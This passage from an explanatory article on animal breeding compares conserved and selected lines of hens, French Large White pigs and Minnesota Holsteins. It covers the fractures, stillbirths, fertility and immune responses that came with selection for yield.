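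The institute's other pairs have the same weakness. Lieboldt and colleagues describe R11, a White Leghorn line that came from Cornell University's Line K in the 1960s, and L68, a New Hampshire line founded in East Germany in the 1970s. L68 is the conserved counterpart to BLA, a commercial Rhode Island Red line, so that pair differs in breed as well as in level of selection. At 16 weeks R11 weighed less than its commercial counterpart, whereas L68 weighed more than BLA.

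Evidence from several lines links high egg output to weak bones, but not consistently. Eusemann and colleagues cite Hocking and colleagues, who found stronger leg and wing bones in traditional breeds than in commercial ones, and Habig and colleagues, who found stronger long bones in the institute's low-performing lines. Eusemann and colleagues had earlier found more fractures in a high-performing brown line than in a low-performing one, but no clear difference among the white lines.

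### Stopping hens from laying

To test whether laying itself leads to fractures, the researchers stopped some hens of each line from laying. Comparing the lines could not answer this, because WLA and G11 also differ in weight, age at first egg and perhaps behaviour. Laying and non-laying hens of the same line share a genetic background, so genes should not create an average difference between the two groups.

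The drug deslorelin stops egg follicles from maturing by acting on the hormones that control the ovary. A first experiment, *Influence of a Sustained Release Deslorelin Acetate Implant on Reproductive Physiology*, tested one implant per hen in a commercial hybrid. Up to 40 percent of the laying hens had a keel fracture, but none of the non-laying hens did. However, the drug also lowered estradiol, a sex hormone that affects bone, and this might have protected the hens' keels instead of the halt in laying.

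The later experiment with WLA and G11 separated the two explanations with four groups per line:

| Group | Hens per line | Lays eggs? | Estradiol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No implant | 38 | Yes | Normal |
| Estradiol implant | 12 | Yes | Raised |
| Deslorelin implant | 38 | No | Lowered |
| Both implants | 12 | No | About normal or higher |

Hens with both implants should have had as many fractures as untreated hens if low estradiol protected the keel, but few if stopping egg production protected it. The researchers gave the first implants shortly after the hens began to lay, renewed them every 90 days and used ultrasound to check for follicles.

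Hens with both implants had few fractures. Compared with untreated hens, their estimated fracture risk was 94 percent lower, and the risk for hens with deslorelin alone was 80 percent lower. Low estradiol therefore cannot explain the protection. The estimated risk was 17 percent higher in laying hens given extra estradiol, but the confidence interval ran from a 48 percent reduction to a 160 percent increase, so the effect is unclear.

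These percentages look more precise than the data allow. Some hens died, and the researchers could not use X-rays in which a hen's legs covered the rear of the keel, where most fractures occur. Few non-laying hens remained in the later counts:

| Age | Non-laying WLA hens with a fracture | Non-laying G11 hens with a fracture |
|---|---|---|
| 33 weeks | 1 of 22 | 0 of 8 |
| 40 weeks | 0 of 19 | 0 of 5 |
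| 50 weeks | 0 of 17 | 1 of 4 |
| 61 weeks | 0 of 17 | 0 of 3 |

The risk estimates used only hens with a usable X-ray at all seven ages. Of those given deslorelin alone, at most eight WLA hens and no G11 hens met this requirement.

In WLA, the effect is still too large to dismiss. At 61 weeks, 20 of 26 untreated hens had a fracture and none of 17 non-laying hens did. If laying made no difference, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million times. Missing hens cannot reverse the result. At 50 weeks, the researchers had usable X-rays for 17 of the 49 WLA hens in the non-laying groups. Even if all the other 32 had broken keels, the rate would be 65 percent, still below the 74 percent in untreated hens. In G11, too few non-laying hens remained to support a conclusion.

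The researchers think it unlikely that deslorelin strengthened bone directly, because similar drugs lower bone density in people. Body weight does not explain the result either, since hens with both implants weighed about the same as untreated hens or more.

Movement is harder to rule out as a cause. Sensors on the floor recorded less activity in non-laying hens towards the end of the experiment, which may mean they had fewer collisions. They also had less reason to fly up to the nest box, which was 70 centimetres above the floor. Laying could thus cause fractures partly through behaviour and partly through loss of calcium. A lower nest box might prevent the fractures caused by behaviour, but not those caused by calcium loss.

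### From no eggs to 320

Stopping a hen from laying is a much larger change than the one breeders made, because hens already laid eggs before breeders raised their output to 320 a year. G11 hens, which lay about 200 a year, also broke their keels.

We can roughly estimate how much the extra eggs might explain by assuming that every egg adds the same small risk of a first fracture and that the two lines are otherwise alike.

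1. By 61 weeks, 43 percent of untreated G11 hens had a fracture, so 57 percent did not.
2. WLA hens lay 320 / 200 = 1.6 times as many eggs.
3. The share of WLA hens without a fracture should then be 0.57^1.6 = 0.41.
4. That predicts fractures in about 59 percent of WLA hens, compared with the 77 percent observed.

On this assumption, the extra eggs account for roughly half of the gap between the lines. The two groups had only 23 and 26 hens, so chance could easily have raised or lowered that share. WLA hens also started laying earlier, which could explain some of the rest. Eusemann and colleagues cite a study in which hens that laid their first egg later were less likely to have a fracture, and they suggest that farmers could delay laying by adjusting the lighting.

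Non-laying hens had denser keels than laying hens by the end, as the calcium explanation predicts. But WLA hens had denser keels than G11 hens for much of the experiment, even though WLA keels broke more often. An X-ray cannot distinguish strong structural bone from weaker medullary bone, and a heavier hen's thicker breast muscle may also have raised the density reading. WLA hens may also have a weakness that density does not measure.

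Breeders can strengthen hens' bones without giving up a productive line. In an experiment reported in Lohmann Information, the Roslin Institute in Scotland and Lohmann Tierzucht selected hens for high or low bone strength within one highly productive White Leghorn line. The two groups came to develop osteoporosis at very different rates. Because both came from the same line, the experiment avoids the doubt about ancestry that affects WLA and G11. It shows that productive hens still carry genetic differences in bone strength, but not how much earlier selection for eggs had weakened their bones.

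## French pigs sired by boars from 1977 and 1998

The German hen lines WLA and G11 are related, but neither descends from the other, so some of their differences may predate the selection. INRA, France's national institute for agricultural research, avoided this problem in pigs by using frozen semen. It bred pigs from Large White boars born in 1977 and from boars of the same population born in 1998, about 11 generations of selection later.

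According to *Genetic trends in maternal and neonatal behaviors* (Canario, Bidanel and Rydhmer, 2014), breeders selected Large Whites for growth, feed efficiency and lean meat until the mid-1980s, added meat quality in 1985, and put strong emphasis on litter size from the end of the decade. In the mid-1990s they measured litter size as the total number of piglets born, so a stillborn piglet counted as much as a live one.

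### Half the genes, double the difference

Smith, who had earlier tried to extract genetic trends from farm records, proposed the frozen-semen method in 1977. Tribout, Caritez and colleagues (2004), in *Estimation, par utilisation de semence congelée, du progrès génétique réalisé en France*, explain how INRA applied it:

1. In 1999, the researchers inseminated modern Large White sows with frozen semen from 17 boars born in 1977 or with semen from 23 boars born in 1998. Each set of boars produced about 30 litters.
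2. From each set of offspring, they chose about 15 males and 80 females at random and mated them with each other.
3. They raised the next generation of both groups on the same farms, with the same feed.

Each group is named for the birth year of its boars. Both groups got half their genes from modern sows, so the difference between them reflects only half the genetic change. The researchers therefore doubled the difference and its standard error. Random mating within a group does not change its average, so the same doubling applies to the original boars' grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

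In one comparison, sows in the 1998 group had 0.7 more stillborn piglets per litter than sows in the 1977 group, with a standard error of 0.3. Doubling this difference gives an estimated genetic trend of about 1.4, with a standard error of 0.6. The doubling makes the size of the change twice as uncertain but doesn't affect the strength of the evidence that a change occurred.

Mating within each group matters for studying births because a piglet's survival may depend on both its own genes and its mother's. If the researchers had mated the 1977 boars' daughters with modern boars, only a quarter of the piglets' genes would have come from the 1977 boars, and doubling the difference between the groups would have understated any effect of the piglets' own genes.

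### What the method assumes

The doubling rule extrapolates from half-modern pigs to the pigs of 1977, which is valid only if the effects of genes add together. Differences in inbreeding, for example, could make it invalid. A boar from 1977 and a modern sow are less closely related than two modern pigs, so their offspring may be less inbred and somewhat hardier, which would make the 1998 group look worse by comparison.

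The boars must also represent their generation, and even a random sample leaves some error. If all the boars contributed equally, sampling 17 and 23 boars would give the doubled difference a standard error of √(1/17 + 1/23), or about 0.32, genetic standard deviations. That is about 0.2 standard deviations of the trait itself if its heritability is 0.4, and about 0.1 if its heritability is 0.1.

Finally, freezing must do no harm. Semen can stay fertile after long storage. According to Farmers Weekly's *World's oldest sheep semen still viable after 50 years*, researchers at the University of Sydney used semen frozen in 1968 to impregnate 34 Merino ewes. But frozen semen may fertilise fewer eggs than fresh semen, which would make litters smaller and could distort a comparison of the first litters in 1999. This should matter much less for later generations, unless they were also sired with frozen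 semen.

### Leaner pigs that grew a little faster

Tribout and colleagues measured growth, carcass composition and meat quality in about 2,000 grandchildren of the original boars. Most of the results below come from their 2004 paper. The feed conversion figure comes from *Estimation of genetic trends in French Large White pigs from 1977 to 1998* (Tribout and colleagues, 2010), which reports a yearly change. The table shows that change multiplied by 21.

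| Trait | Estimated genetic change, 1977 to 1998 |
|---|---|
| Daily weight gain from 10 weeks to slaughter | +77 ± 27 g |
| Feed eaten per kilogram gained | −0.29 ± 0.11 kg |
| Backfat thickness at 20 weeks | −5.2 ± 0.7 mm |
| Lean meat as a share of the carcass | +8.6 ± 1.7 percentage points |
| Carcass length | −7 ± 11 mm |
| Final pH of one ham muscle | −0.16 ± 0.07 |

Breeders changed the pigs' body composition far more than their growth rate. Daily gain rose by about 9 percent of the average, while backfat fell by 2.7 standard deviations. The sampling of boars cannot explain a drop that large. The pigs also needed less feed per kilogram gained, without clearly eating more each day.

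Effects on the meat were mixed. Fat within the loin muscle stayed at about 2.45 percent, and one ham muscle held water better. But the muscles tended to become more acidic, which lowers their quality for processing, and the backfat contained more water and more polyunsaturated fat. All the pigs lacked the halothane-sensitivity gene, which makes pigs prone to severe stress reactions and poor meat, so the results exclude any effect breeders had by changing how common the gene was.

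Tribout and colleagues tested 58 traits. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about three would appear to change by chance even if selection had affected none of them, so the researchers required p < 0.0022. The changes in backfat and lean meat easily met this stricter threshold, and growth from weaning to slaughter also met it. Growth from 10 weeks narrowly missed it, and the changes in acidity did not meet it.

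### More piglets, and more of them stillborn

The first results on litters came from the original boars' daughters. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Tribout, Caritez and colleagues (2003) estimated that selection had added 2.9 piglets to each litter over 21 years, but that 0.8 of these, more than a quarter, were stillborn.

Silalahi, Tribout and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of the effects of selection on French Large White reproductive performance*, followed the daughters through up to six litters. Multiplying their yearly trends by 21 gives:

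| Per litter | Estimated genetic change, 1977 to 1998 |
|---|---|
| Eggs released | +4.6 ± 1.5 |
| Piglets born, alive or dead | +2.5 ± 0.8 |
| Piglets born alive | +1.9 ± 0.8 |

By these estimates, fewer than half of the extra eggs became live piglets. Silalahi and colleagues measured eggs in only some of the litters, and another figure in their summary implies an increase of 3.6 eggs instead of 4.6. With either figure, losses before birth were larger than losses during birth.

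The number of live piglets also became less predictable. After allowing for known influences such as the number of earlier litters, its standard deviation was 2.7 piglets in the 1998 group and 2.0 in the 1977 group. The sows' productive life shortened by an estimated 187 days (standard error 82), roughly the time needed for one more litter, since pregnancy and suckling together take about 141 days. Most measures of sexual development changed little.

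### Stillbirths among the granddaughters' litters

To find out why more piglets were stillborn, researchers watched the original boars' granddaughters give birth. *Evolutions génétiques entre 1977 et 1998 des caractéristiques des porcelets* (Canario, Rydhmer and colleagues, 2007) covers 68 litters in the 1977 group and 69 in the 1998 group, with 1,679 piglets in all. The researchers did not induce births, and helped a sow only in an emergency. They froze the piglets that appeared stillborn and later dissected most of them to test whether the lungs floated. Lungs that float contain air, which means the piglet had breathed. Of the 128 piglets they examined, five had been alive at birth.

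| | 1977 group | 1998 group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piglets born, first litters | 11.8 | 12.1 | 0.74 |
| Piglets born, second litters | 12.1 | 13.4 | 0.18 |
| Stillborn piglets per litter | 0.81 | 1.48 | 0.03 |
| Probability that a piglet was stillborn | 5.4% | 10.2% | 0.003 |
| Birth weight, adjusted for litter size | 1.24 kg | 1.37 kg | 0.004 |
| Length of farrowing, first litters | 2.5 h | 2.5 h | 0.93 |
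| Length of farrowing, second litters | 3.2 h | 3.7 h | 0.38 |

The evidence for a litter-size gap is clearer when the count includes piglets that died in the womb. Second litters then averaged 12.3 piglets in the 1977 group and 14.6 in the 1998 group (p = 0.04), while first litters still hardly differed. The researchers used frozen semen for the first litters in both groups, which may have hidden a genetic difference in litter size.

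Canario and colleagues write that piglets in the 1998 group were four times as likely to be stillborn, but 10.2 percent is only about twice 5.4 percent. The larger figure seems to come from applying the doubling rule to odds:

1. The odds of stillbirth are 0.102 / 0.898 = 0.114 in the 1998 group and 0.054 / 0.946 = 0.057 in the 1977 group.
2. The odds therefore differ by a factor of 2 between the groups.
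3. The groups show half of the genetic change. Researchers analyse odds on a logarithmic scale, where doubling a difference means squaring the ratio, so the full change is a factor of 4.

On this scale, the pigs of 1977 would have had a stillbirth rate of about 2.8 percent. Doubling the difference in percentage points instead gives 0.6 percent. Both rates are extrapolations and depend heavily on the choice of scale, whereas the twofold difference between the groups was observed directly.

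The twofold difference may be too high. *Estimation of the effects of selection on French Large White sow and piglet performance* (Silalahi, Tribout and colleagues, 2017) covers the larger experiment with the original boars' daughters, which included 6,325 piglets. It found a 40 percent higher probability of stillbirth in the 1998 group. Squaring 1.4 gives roughly a doubling over the 21 years, instead of a fourfold rise.

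The stillbirth gap between the 1977 and 1998 groups was larger among the boars' granddaughters than among their daughters. This is some evidence against the 1977 group having done better mainly because its ancestors came from different decades, which would have made it less inbred. A benefit from lower inbreeding should have been greatest among the daughters and smaller among the granddaughters, though chance could have hidden a small effect of inbreeding.

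### Causes that the births make less likely

Crowding in the womb, caused by selection for large litters, cannot be the whole cause of the additional stillbirths in the 1998 group. That group also had more stillbirths in first litters, according to *Estimation of genetic trends from 1977 to 1998 for farrowing characteristics*, the English account of the same study. The two groups' first litters were almost the same size. Crowding may still have contributed to stillbirths in second litters.

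Low birth weight does not explain the rise either. In both groups, stillborn piglets weighed about 100 grams less than live ones, but selection had made both stillborn and live piglets heavier on average. Stillborn piglets in the 1998 group averaged 1.28 kilograms, almost as much as the 1.30 kilograms averaged by live piglets in the 1977 group. If weight alone determined survival, stillbirths should have become rarer.

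The researchers also found no sign that births had become slower in first litters. Piglets born late in a farrowing were much more likely to be stillborn, but this was true of both groups, so it does not explain why the 1998 group lost more. In second litters, farrowing lasted about half an hour longer in the 1998 group. With only 45 timed farrowings, the study could not establish whether this was a real delay or chance.

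The share of piglets born wrapped in or obstructed by a membrane did not differ significantly between the groups, nor did the share born hind end first. Birth weights within a litter were no more uneven in the 1998 group. In the larger experiment, however, the 1998 group's weights were more uneven, with a standard deviation of 358 grams compared with 336, so unevenness could account for a small part of the rise.

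Among stillborn piglets, umbilical cords averaged 34 centimetres in the 1998 group and 25 in the 1977 group. Blood remained in 26 of 69 cords in the 1998 group and in 23 of 38 in the 1977 group. Knots were rare, but nine of the ten occurred in the 1998 group. A long cord can tangle or knot more easily, and a cord without blood may have broken before the piglet could breathe. These findings point to a lack of oxygen but don't establish its cause, and the researchers measured cord length only in piglets that had died.

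The sow's body condition may also matter. Sows in the 1998 group were leaner than those in the 1977 group, though not lighter, and within the 1998 group the thinner sows had more stillbirths. Canario and colleagues report that accounting for fatness reduced the unexplained variation in stillbirth in this group by about 20 percent. All the sows ate the same diet in pregnancy, so leaner sows may have lacked reserves that a richer diet could have supplied. An experiment could test this by feeding some sows from each group a richer diet. If that prevented the additional stillbirths in the 1998 group, those stillbirths would depend on an interaction between genes and husbandry, as much of the leg disease in North Carolina's broilers did.

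### Heavier but less mature newborns

Piglets in the 1998 group were heavier but seemed physically less ready for life outside the womb. Canario, Père and colleagues (2007), in *Estimation of genetic trends from 1977 to 1998 of body composition*, dissected 18 newborns from the 1977 group and 19 from the 1998 group. The 1998 piglets' carcasses contained less dry matter, protein and energy. Their livers were smaller for their body weight and held less glycogen, a stored carbohydrate that supplies energy before a piglet has drunk enough milk.

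Piglets in the 1998 group also had lower blood glucose, based on samples from 75 piglets in the 1977 group and 90 in the 1998 group. A piglet with little glycogen and low blood glucose has less energy to keep warm and reach its mother's udder. The researchers concluded that selection for lean growth and larger litters had made piglets less mature at birth. Pregnancy was also about 0.7 days shorter in the 1998 group, which may have contributed to the lower maturity.

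Some of the other differences are less certain. Canario, Tribout and colleagues (2005) dissected 12 and 9 piglets for an earlier analysis, *Estimation, par utilisation de semence congelée, des effets de la sélection réalisée*, and found less protein in the muscles of the 1998 group. The 2007 analysis used more piglets and did not find this difference. The earlier analysis reported no change in the growth hormone IGF-1, whereas the later one reported a decline, although both used blood from the same numbers of piglets and litters. Both analyses found the smaller livers with less glycogen.

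### Quieter sows and less mobile piglets

Canario, Bidanel and Rydhmer studied videos of the granddaughters giving birth. They analysed the first hour of 43 farrowings in the 1977 group and 36 in the 1998 group, but the first six hours of only 23 and 21. People in the room also scored the newborns' movement on a scale from 0 to 2.

| | 1977 group | 1998 group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in six hours, second litters | 19 min | 5 min | 0.004 |
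| Rooting in six hours, second litters | 11 min | 2 min | 0.001 |
| Watching piglets in six hours, first litters | 38 min | 18 min | 0.003 |
| Response to a piglet's nose contact, second litters | 48% | 64% | 0.01 |
| Piglet mobility, first litters | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| Piglet mobility, second litters | 1.50 | 1.23 | 0.003 |
| Time until a piglet touched the udder | 43 min | 57 min | 0.14 |

Rooting means pushing at the floor or straw with the snout, which sows do when they build a nest. In second litters, newborns in the 1998 group also had trouble breathing more often (7 percent, compared with 3 percent in the 1977 group). Breathing trouble and low mobility are consistent with oxygen shortage and immaturity.

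The sows' behaviour is harder to interpret. In 2007, Canario and colleagues suggested that the restless sows of the 1977 group were more anxious and that modern sows seemed more maternal. A sow that lies quietly on her side is less likely to crush a piglet and leaves her udder within reach. In 2014, with the same numbers of filmed farrowings, Canario and colleagues gave more weight to the possibility that modern sows were inactive because giving birth had exhausted them. They concluded that the welfare of sows and newborns had declined.

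The link between lying down and stillbirth is inconclusive. In the 1998 group, sows that spent more of the first hour lying on their side had fewer stillbirths, but sows that spent more of the first four hours that way had more. Sows might lie still because a difficult birth has exhausted them, or because they are calm and the birth is easy. Each sow's crate also gave her a space only 60 centimetres wide, which limited how she could respond to her piglets.

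The samples were small, especially for six-hour behaviour in first litters, where the researchers had videos of eight sows from the 1977 group and six from the 1998 group. They also tested many behaviours without a strict threshold like the one Tribout and colleagues used for carcass traits. The piglets' lower mobility is better supported than most of the sow results, because it appeared in both first and second litters and the data covered almost 1,000 newborns. But many were siblings, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated piglets would.

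Sows in the two groups reacted similarly when a person handled a newborn, and the number of live-born piglets that died within two days did not differ significantly (0.85 and 1.12 per litter).

### Exchanging half-litters

A piglet may grow slowly because of its own genes or because its mother nurses it poorly. Geneticists call the influence of the piglet's own genes a direct effect and that of its mother's genes a maternal effect. The two normally occur together because sows in the 1998 group raise piglets from the same group.

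Silalahi and colleagues separated them by cross-fostering, which means giving piglets to another sow to nurse. They used 74 daughters of the 1977 boars and 89 daughters of the 1998 boars, each mated within her own group. The day after farrowing, they exchanged half-litters between the groups, so that every sow in the exchange nursed both kinds of piglet:

| | Nursed by a 1977-group sow | Nursed by a 1998-group sow |
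|---|---|---|
| **1977-group piglets** | A | B |
| **1998-group piglets** | C | D |

Comparing A with C, or B with D, shows the direct effect, because the piglets differ but have the same nurses. Comparing A with B, or C with D, shows the maternal effect of nursing, because the piglets belong to the same group but have different nurses. Splitting litters also helps separate the effects of nursing from those of the womb, because littermates shared a womb but are nursed by different sows.

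Direct effects on growth had not changed between 1977 and 1998, but maternal effects had, by an estimated 33 grams a day (standard error 13) over the first three weeks, or about 14 percent of average growth. Silalahi and colleagues call this trend negative but print the figure with a plus sign. The plus sign is probably a mistake, because they also conclude that selection harmed piglets partly through their mothers, which suggests a loss.

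If so, piglets in the 1998 group could have grown as fast as those in the 1977 group, but the sows that nursed them supported less growth. The reason is unclear, because the two groups of sows did not differ in weight, feed intake or the composition of their colostrum (first milk) and later milk. They could have differed in how much milk they gave or how often they let piglets suckle.

The 1998 group's piglets were 40 percent more likely to be stillborn and 28 percent more likely to die on the first day. Cross-fostering cannot separate the causes of these deaths, because it took place on the second day. The mother's womb, her behaviour at farrowing and the piglet's own genes could all have contributed.

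Reciprocal crosses could separate some of these causes. Researchers would mate sows from the 1977 group with boars from the 1998 group, and vice versa. Piglets from the two crosses would have nearly the same mixture of genes on average, but their mothers would come from different groups. If stillbirths were more common in litters from 1998-group sows, the mother's genes would be at least part of the cause.

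### Stress hormones and the cost of leanness

Selection also seems to have altered the pigs' stress hormones. Foury, Tribout and colleagues studied the grandchildren of the original boars in *Estimation of genetic trends from 1977 to 2000 for stress-responsive systems* (2009). Canario and colleagues report that pigs in the 1998 group had lower levels of corticosteroids, a family of hormones that includes cortisol.

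The modern pigs' low cortisol does not necessarily mean that they felt less stress, because cortisol also affects how the body uses energy, and pigs with a genetic tendency towards lean growth tend to produce less of it. Canario and colleagues suggest that selection for leanness may therefore have made pigs more sensitive to stress. They also cite research in which piglets with a better genetic chance of survival had higher cortisol and resembled piglets from fatter lines, so selection against fat could have made newborns less mature even without larger litters. But Foury and colleagues tested growing pigs, so their results don't show that newborns in the 1998 group had too little cortisol.

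The experiment measured the combined effect of selection for leanness and for litter size, so it cannot show which did more to raise stillbirths. Semen from boars born in the mid-1980s would help separate the two, because breeders had already selected for lean growth by then but had not yet put much emphasis on litter size. If a group bred from those boars had as many stillbirths as the 1998 group, the earlier selection for lean growth would probably be the main cause.

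## Dairy cows: the Minnesota herd and the New Zealand strain trial

INRA's pigs got half their genes from modern sows, so the researchers had to double every difference between the groups. A dairy experiment at the University of Minnesota doesn't need this correction, because its control cows have old genes on both sides of their pedigree. The university has bred this line of Holsteins since 1964 with semen from bulls of that time, and it keeps the cows beside modern Holsteins.

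### Two lines from one herd

Charles Young set up the experiment as part of a project of the north central states. The university paired the foundation cows by genetic merit and assigned them to two lines (Crooker, *Unique herd of Holsteins could help increase resistance to mastitis*). It bred every generation of cows in the selected line to the four bulls with the highest predicted transmitting ability for milk that year (Jones, Hansen and Chester-Jones, 1994, *Response of Health Care to Selection for Milk Yield of Dairy Cattle*). Predicted transmitting ability is an estimate of the genetic advantage a bull passes to his daughters.

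The control cows were bred to bulls that had been average for milk in 1964. Achen (2018) reports in *What 1960's Holstein genetics look like today* that the university started with 20 such bulls and collected semen from their sons when the original supply ran low. A federal store in Colorado now holds enough semen for more than 100 years.

Splitting matched pairs should have made the lines nearly equal at the start, but Crooker doesn't report how close they were or whether the cows in each pair were assigned at random. A small initial difference would fade, because each generation of outside bulls halves the foundation cows' share of the genes. After five generations, that share is about 3 percent in the selected line. It may shrink more slowly in the control line if the bulls' sons had mothers from the herd.

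The control cows still give about 6,500 kilograms of milk per lactation, while yields in the selected line have kept rising. *Effect of bovine genotype on innate immune response of heifers* (2019) reports 6,200 kilograms for the control line and 11,100 for the selected line, a gap of 4,900. The average American Holstein's milk yield rose by almost the same amount between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms a year, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019).

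This seems to conflict with the pedigree estimates that Hill reports, which attribute only about half of the American increase to genes. If better husbandry produced the other half, the control cows' yield should have risen too. The control line may have declined genetically while better husbandry made up the loss, though Ma and colleagues describe its genetic drift as insignificant. Or cows of the 1964 type may not give much more milk under better husbandry, just as the 1957 chickens grew hardly any faster on the 2001 feed. Minnesota's husbandry may also have improved less than the national average.

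### Health costs and milk income

Jones and colleagues studied 236 selected and 227 control cows born between 1975 and 1990. For each cow, they recorded spending on veterinary treatment, drugs, health supplies and the attendants' labour. A selected cow cost $28.22 more than a control cow in her first lactation. When the researchers included later lactations, the difference was $49.44 per lactation.

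Most of this difference came from mastitis, an infection or inflammation of the udder, but the gap in mastitis costs did not widen over the 16 years. Costs for reproduction, digestion and ketosis (a disorder in which a cow breaks down body fat faster than she can use it) rose faster in the selected line, but costs for lameness, milk fever, breathing problems and other udder problems did not.

The selected line's yield was still rising, so the mastitis gap should have widened if every extra kilogram of milk brought a little more mastitis. The oldest cows in the study were already the product of up to 11 years of selection, so much of the harm may have come early. Mastitis costs may also have varied too much from year to year for a trend to show.

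Most of the spending fell within 20 days of calving. The researchers found little evidence that the lines differed among heifers that had not yet calved or cows between lactations. This suggests that the selected cows' problems were related to calving and producing milk rather than to general frailty.

Jones and colleagues report the costs but not the value of the extra milk. National yields allow a rough comparison:

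1. American yields rose by about 125 kilograms a year between 1964 and 2004. Ma and colleagues say that the selected line followed this trend while the control line stayed level.
2. The average cow in the health study was in milk around 1985. By then, the gap between the lines would have been about 21 × 125 = 2,600 kilograms.
3. The additional health cost was therefore $49.44 / 2,600, or about 2 cents per additional kilogram.

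If a farmer earned 10 cents per extra kilogram of milk after feed costs, the extra milk would bring in $260, about five times the extra health cost. The 10-cent margin is hypothetical, but selection would have been profitable at any margin above 2 cents. The true break-even margin is somewhat higher because the recorded costs leave out milk lost to illness and the cost of replacing sick cows.

Genomic testing of more recent cows gave a similar result. In *Dairy Wellness Traits from genomic testing with a control Holstein cow population*, Heins, Pereira and colleagues tested 45 control cows and 64 contemporary Holsteins in 2017. On average, the control cows rated $132 better on an index of health alone but $1,147 worse on an index that also counts production. A farmer who bred for profit would therefore have had little reason to go back to the old type. Neither index includes a value for the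 pain of an infected udder.

### Fertility and hormones

American Holsteins of 2004 took about 30 days longer to conceive than those of 1964. In Minnesota, where the selected and control lines lived under the same management, Ma and colleagues report that daughter pregnancy rate fell steadily in the selected line, as it did nationally, but stayed level in the control line. Daughter pregnancy rate is the share of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that conceive in each 21-day period.

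The comparison is strong evidence that selection lowered fertility. The United States had no genetic evaluation for daughter pregnancy rate until 2003, so breeders could hardly have selected against it on purpose. Ma and colleagues describe their trends both as changes in the animals' observed traits and as changes in genetic merit, so it is unclear which the trends show. If the flat trend in the control line comes from genetic evaluations, it depends partly on the assumptions behind them. Brad Heins, who manages the control herd, also told Achen that the old cows are more fertile than modern ones, have fewer health problems and carry more body condition (stored fat).

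The explanation may be hormonal. Growth hormone normally prompts the liver to make insulin-like growth factor I (IGF-I). In high-producing cows, the liver stops responding to growth hormone in early lactation and makes less IGF-I (Lucy, Verkerk and colleagues, 2009). Researchers think this helps direct nutrients to the udder. That may leave the cow with less energy for her own reserves and for becoming pregnant again.

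In *Effects of Genetic Selection for Milk Yield on Somatotropin, Insulin-Like Growth Factor-I*, Weber, Wallace and colleagues (2007) looked for such changes in 30 control and 36 selected cows on the same diets, sampling them from four weeks before calving until 280 days after. In *Host- and genotype-specific transcriptomic responses to Mycoplasma bovis infection*, Kaplan, Sarlo Davila and colleagues (2026) cite this work as evidence that selection altered the cows' metabolism and hormones, but describe the harm to health and reproduction as a hypothesis. The rising ketosis costs in the selected line fit that hypothesis.

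### Infecting cows with E. coli

The Minnesota researchers and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) have tested directly whether control cows resist mastitis better than contemporary cows. In *Effect of Holstein genotype on immune response to an intramammary Escherichia coli*, Lippolis, Putz and colleagues (2022) studied five control and seven contemporary cows in their first lactation. They put about 430 live *E. coli* bacteria into one quarter of each cow's udder and followed the cows for 11 days.

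The contemporary cows had more bacteria in their milk than the control cows from six hours until two and a half days after infection. They also developed higher fevers, and more of a blood protein leaked into their milk, a sign of tissue damage. The number of white blood cells in their blood fell, unlike in the control cows. Lippolis and colleagues concluded that the control cows largely contained the infection within the udder, while the response spread through the body in the contemporary cows.

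This is good evidence of a difference in how the cows handled one strain of *E. coli*, but it comes from only 12 animals. Sarlo Davila, a USDA animal scientist, wrote in 2024 that researchers had shown the unselected Holsteins to be mastitis-resistant, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. She also wrote that they had lower counts of somatic cells, which are mostly white blood cells that enter the milk to fight infection. Kaplan and colleagues repeat the claim about cell counts, but Lippolis and colleagues found no difference in the counts after the first day.

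Other experiments used endotoxin, a component of the outer wall of *E. coli* and other Gram-negative bacteria. After an injection, control animals produced more of the immune signals TNF-α and IL-6 than contemporary ones, according to Kaplan and colleagues. In the udder infection, however, the contemporary cows had more IL-6 in their milk. These results are compatible because live bacteria, unlike injected endotoxin, can multiply. A strong early response may kill them before they provoke a larger one.

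Some of the endotoxin experiments used heifers, which do not yet produce milk, so the difference in immune response can't come only from the stress of producing a lot of milk. But Jones and colleagues found little difference in heifers' health costs. The weaker response may do noticeable harm only once a cow has calved and bacteria can reach a milk-filled udder.

The difference may also depend on the type of bacteria. The University of Minnesota's *Unique herd of U of M Holsteins can help reduce mastitis* (2023) describes tests in which researchers exposed blood to bacterial components. Blood from contemporary cows released less of the signal IL-1β in response to Gram-negative bacteria. The difference was less distinct for Gram-positive bacteria, which include other common causes of mastitis.

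In the most recent study, Kaplan and colleagues infected blood cells from seven cows of each type with *Mycoplasma bovis*, which causes mastitis and pneumonia. After 24 hours, infection had changed the activity of 4,871 genes in the control cows' cells and 3,904 in the contemporary cows' cells. Only the control cows' cells increased the activity of the gene for interferon gamma, a signal that helps the body destroy infected cells. Sarlo Davila had earlier reported a proportionally larger difference in cells exposed to intracellular bacteria, with 284 genes changing activity in control cows' cells and 128 in contemporary cows' cells.

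The number of changes in gene activity is a poor measure of resistance. In the *E. coli* infection, the contemporary cows had 4 to 90 times as many of these changes in their blood as the control cows, and were sicker. Yet researchers interpret the larger response of the control cows' cells in the laboratory as a strength. Both interpretations could be right, since blood from a live cow partly reflects how far an infection has spread, whereas the isolated cells all received a similar dose. But the laboratory result doesn't establish that control cows would suffer less from *Mycoplasma*. Kaplan and colleagues call for more infections of live animals.

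### Higher cell counts on pasture

Heins and colleagues kept control and contemporary cows together in a grazing herd in Morris, Minnesota. The cows first calved between 2011 and 2017. Their cell scores seem to contradict the infection experiments:

| | Control cows | Contemporary cows |
|---|---|---|
| Milk in first lactation | 4,114 kg | 6,563 kg |
| Fat and protein in first lactation | 272 kg | 450 kg |
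| Somatic cell score | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Genomic score for mastitis | 108 | 102 |
| Genomic score for lameness | 106 | 101 |
| Genomic score for displaced stomach | 105 | 102 |
| Genomic score for ketosis | 101 | 102 |

A high somatic cell score usually suggests more udder infection, so the control cows were worse off by this measure. However, they had higher genomic scores, which predict better health. These predictions rely on links between genetic markers and disease in modern cattle, which may not hold in cows of the 1964 type.

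The higher cell score could simply reflect the control cows' lower yield, because the same number of cells is more concentrated in less milk. A score of 3 means 100,000 cells per millilitre, and each point above that doubles the number.

1. A score of 3.2 corresponds to about 115,000 cells per millilitre and a score of 2.5 to about 71,000. The control cows' milk therefore had 1.62 times the concentration.
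2. The contemporary cows gave 6,563 / 4,114 = 1.60 times as much milk.
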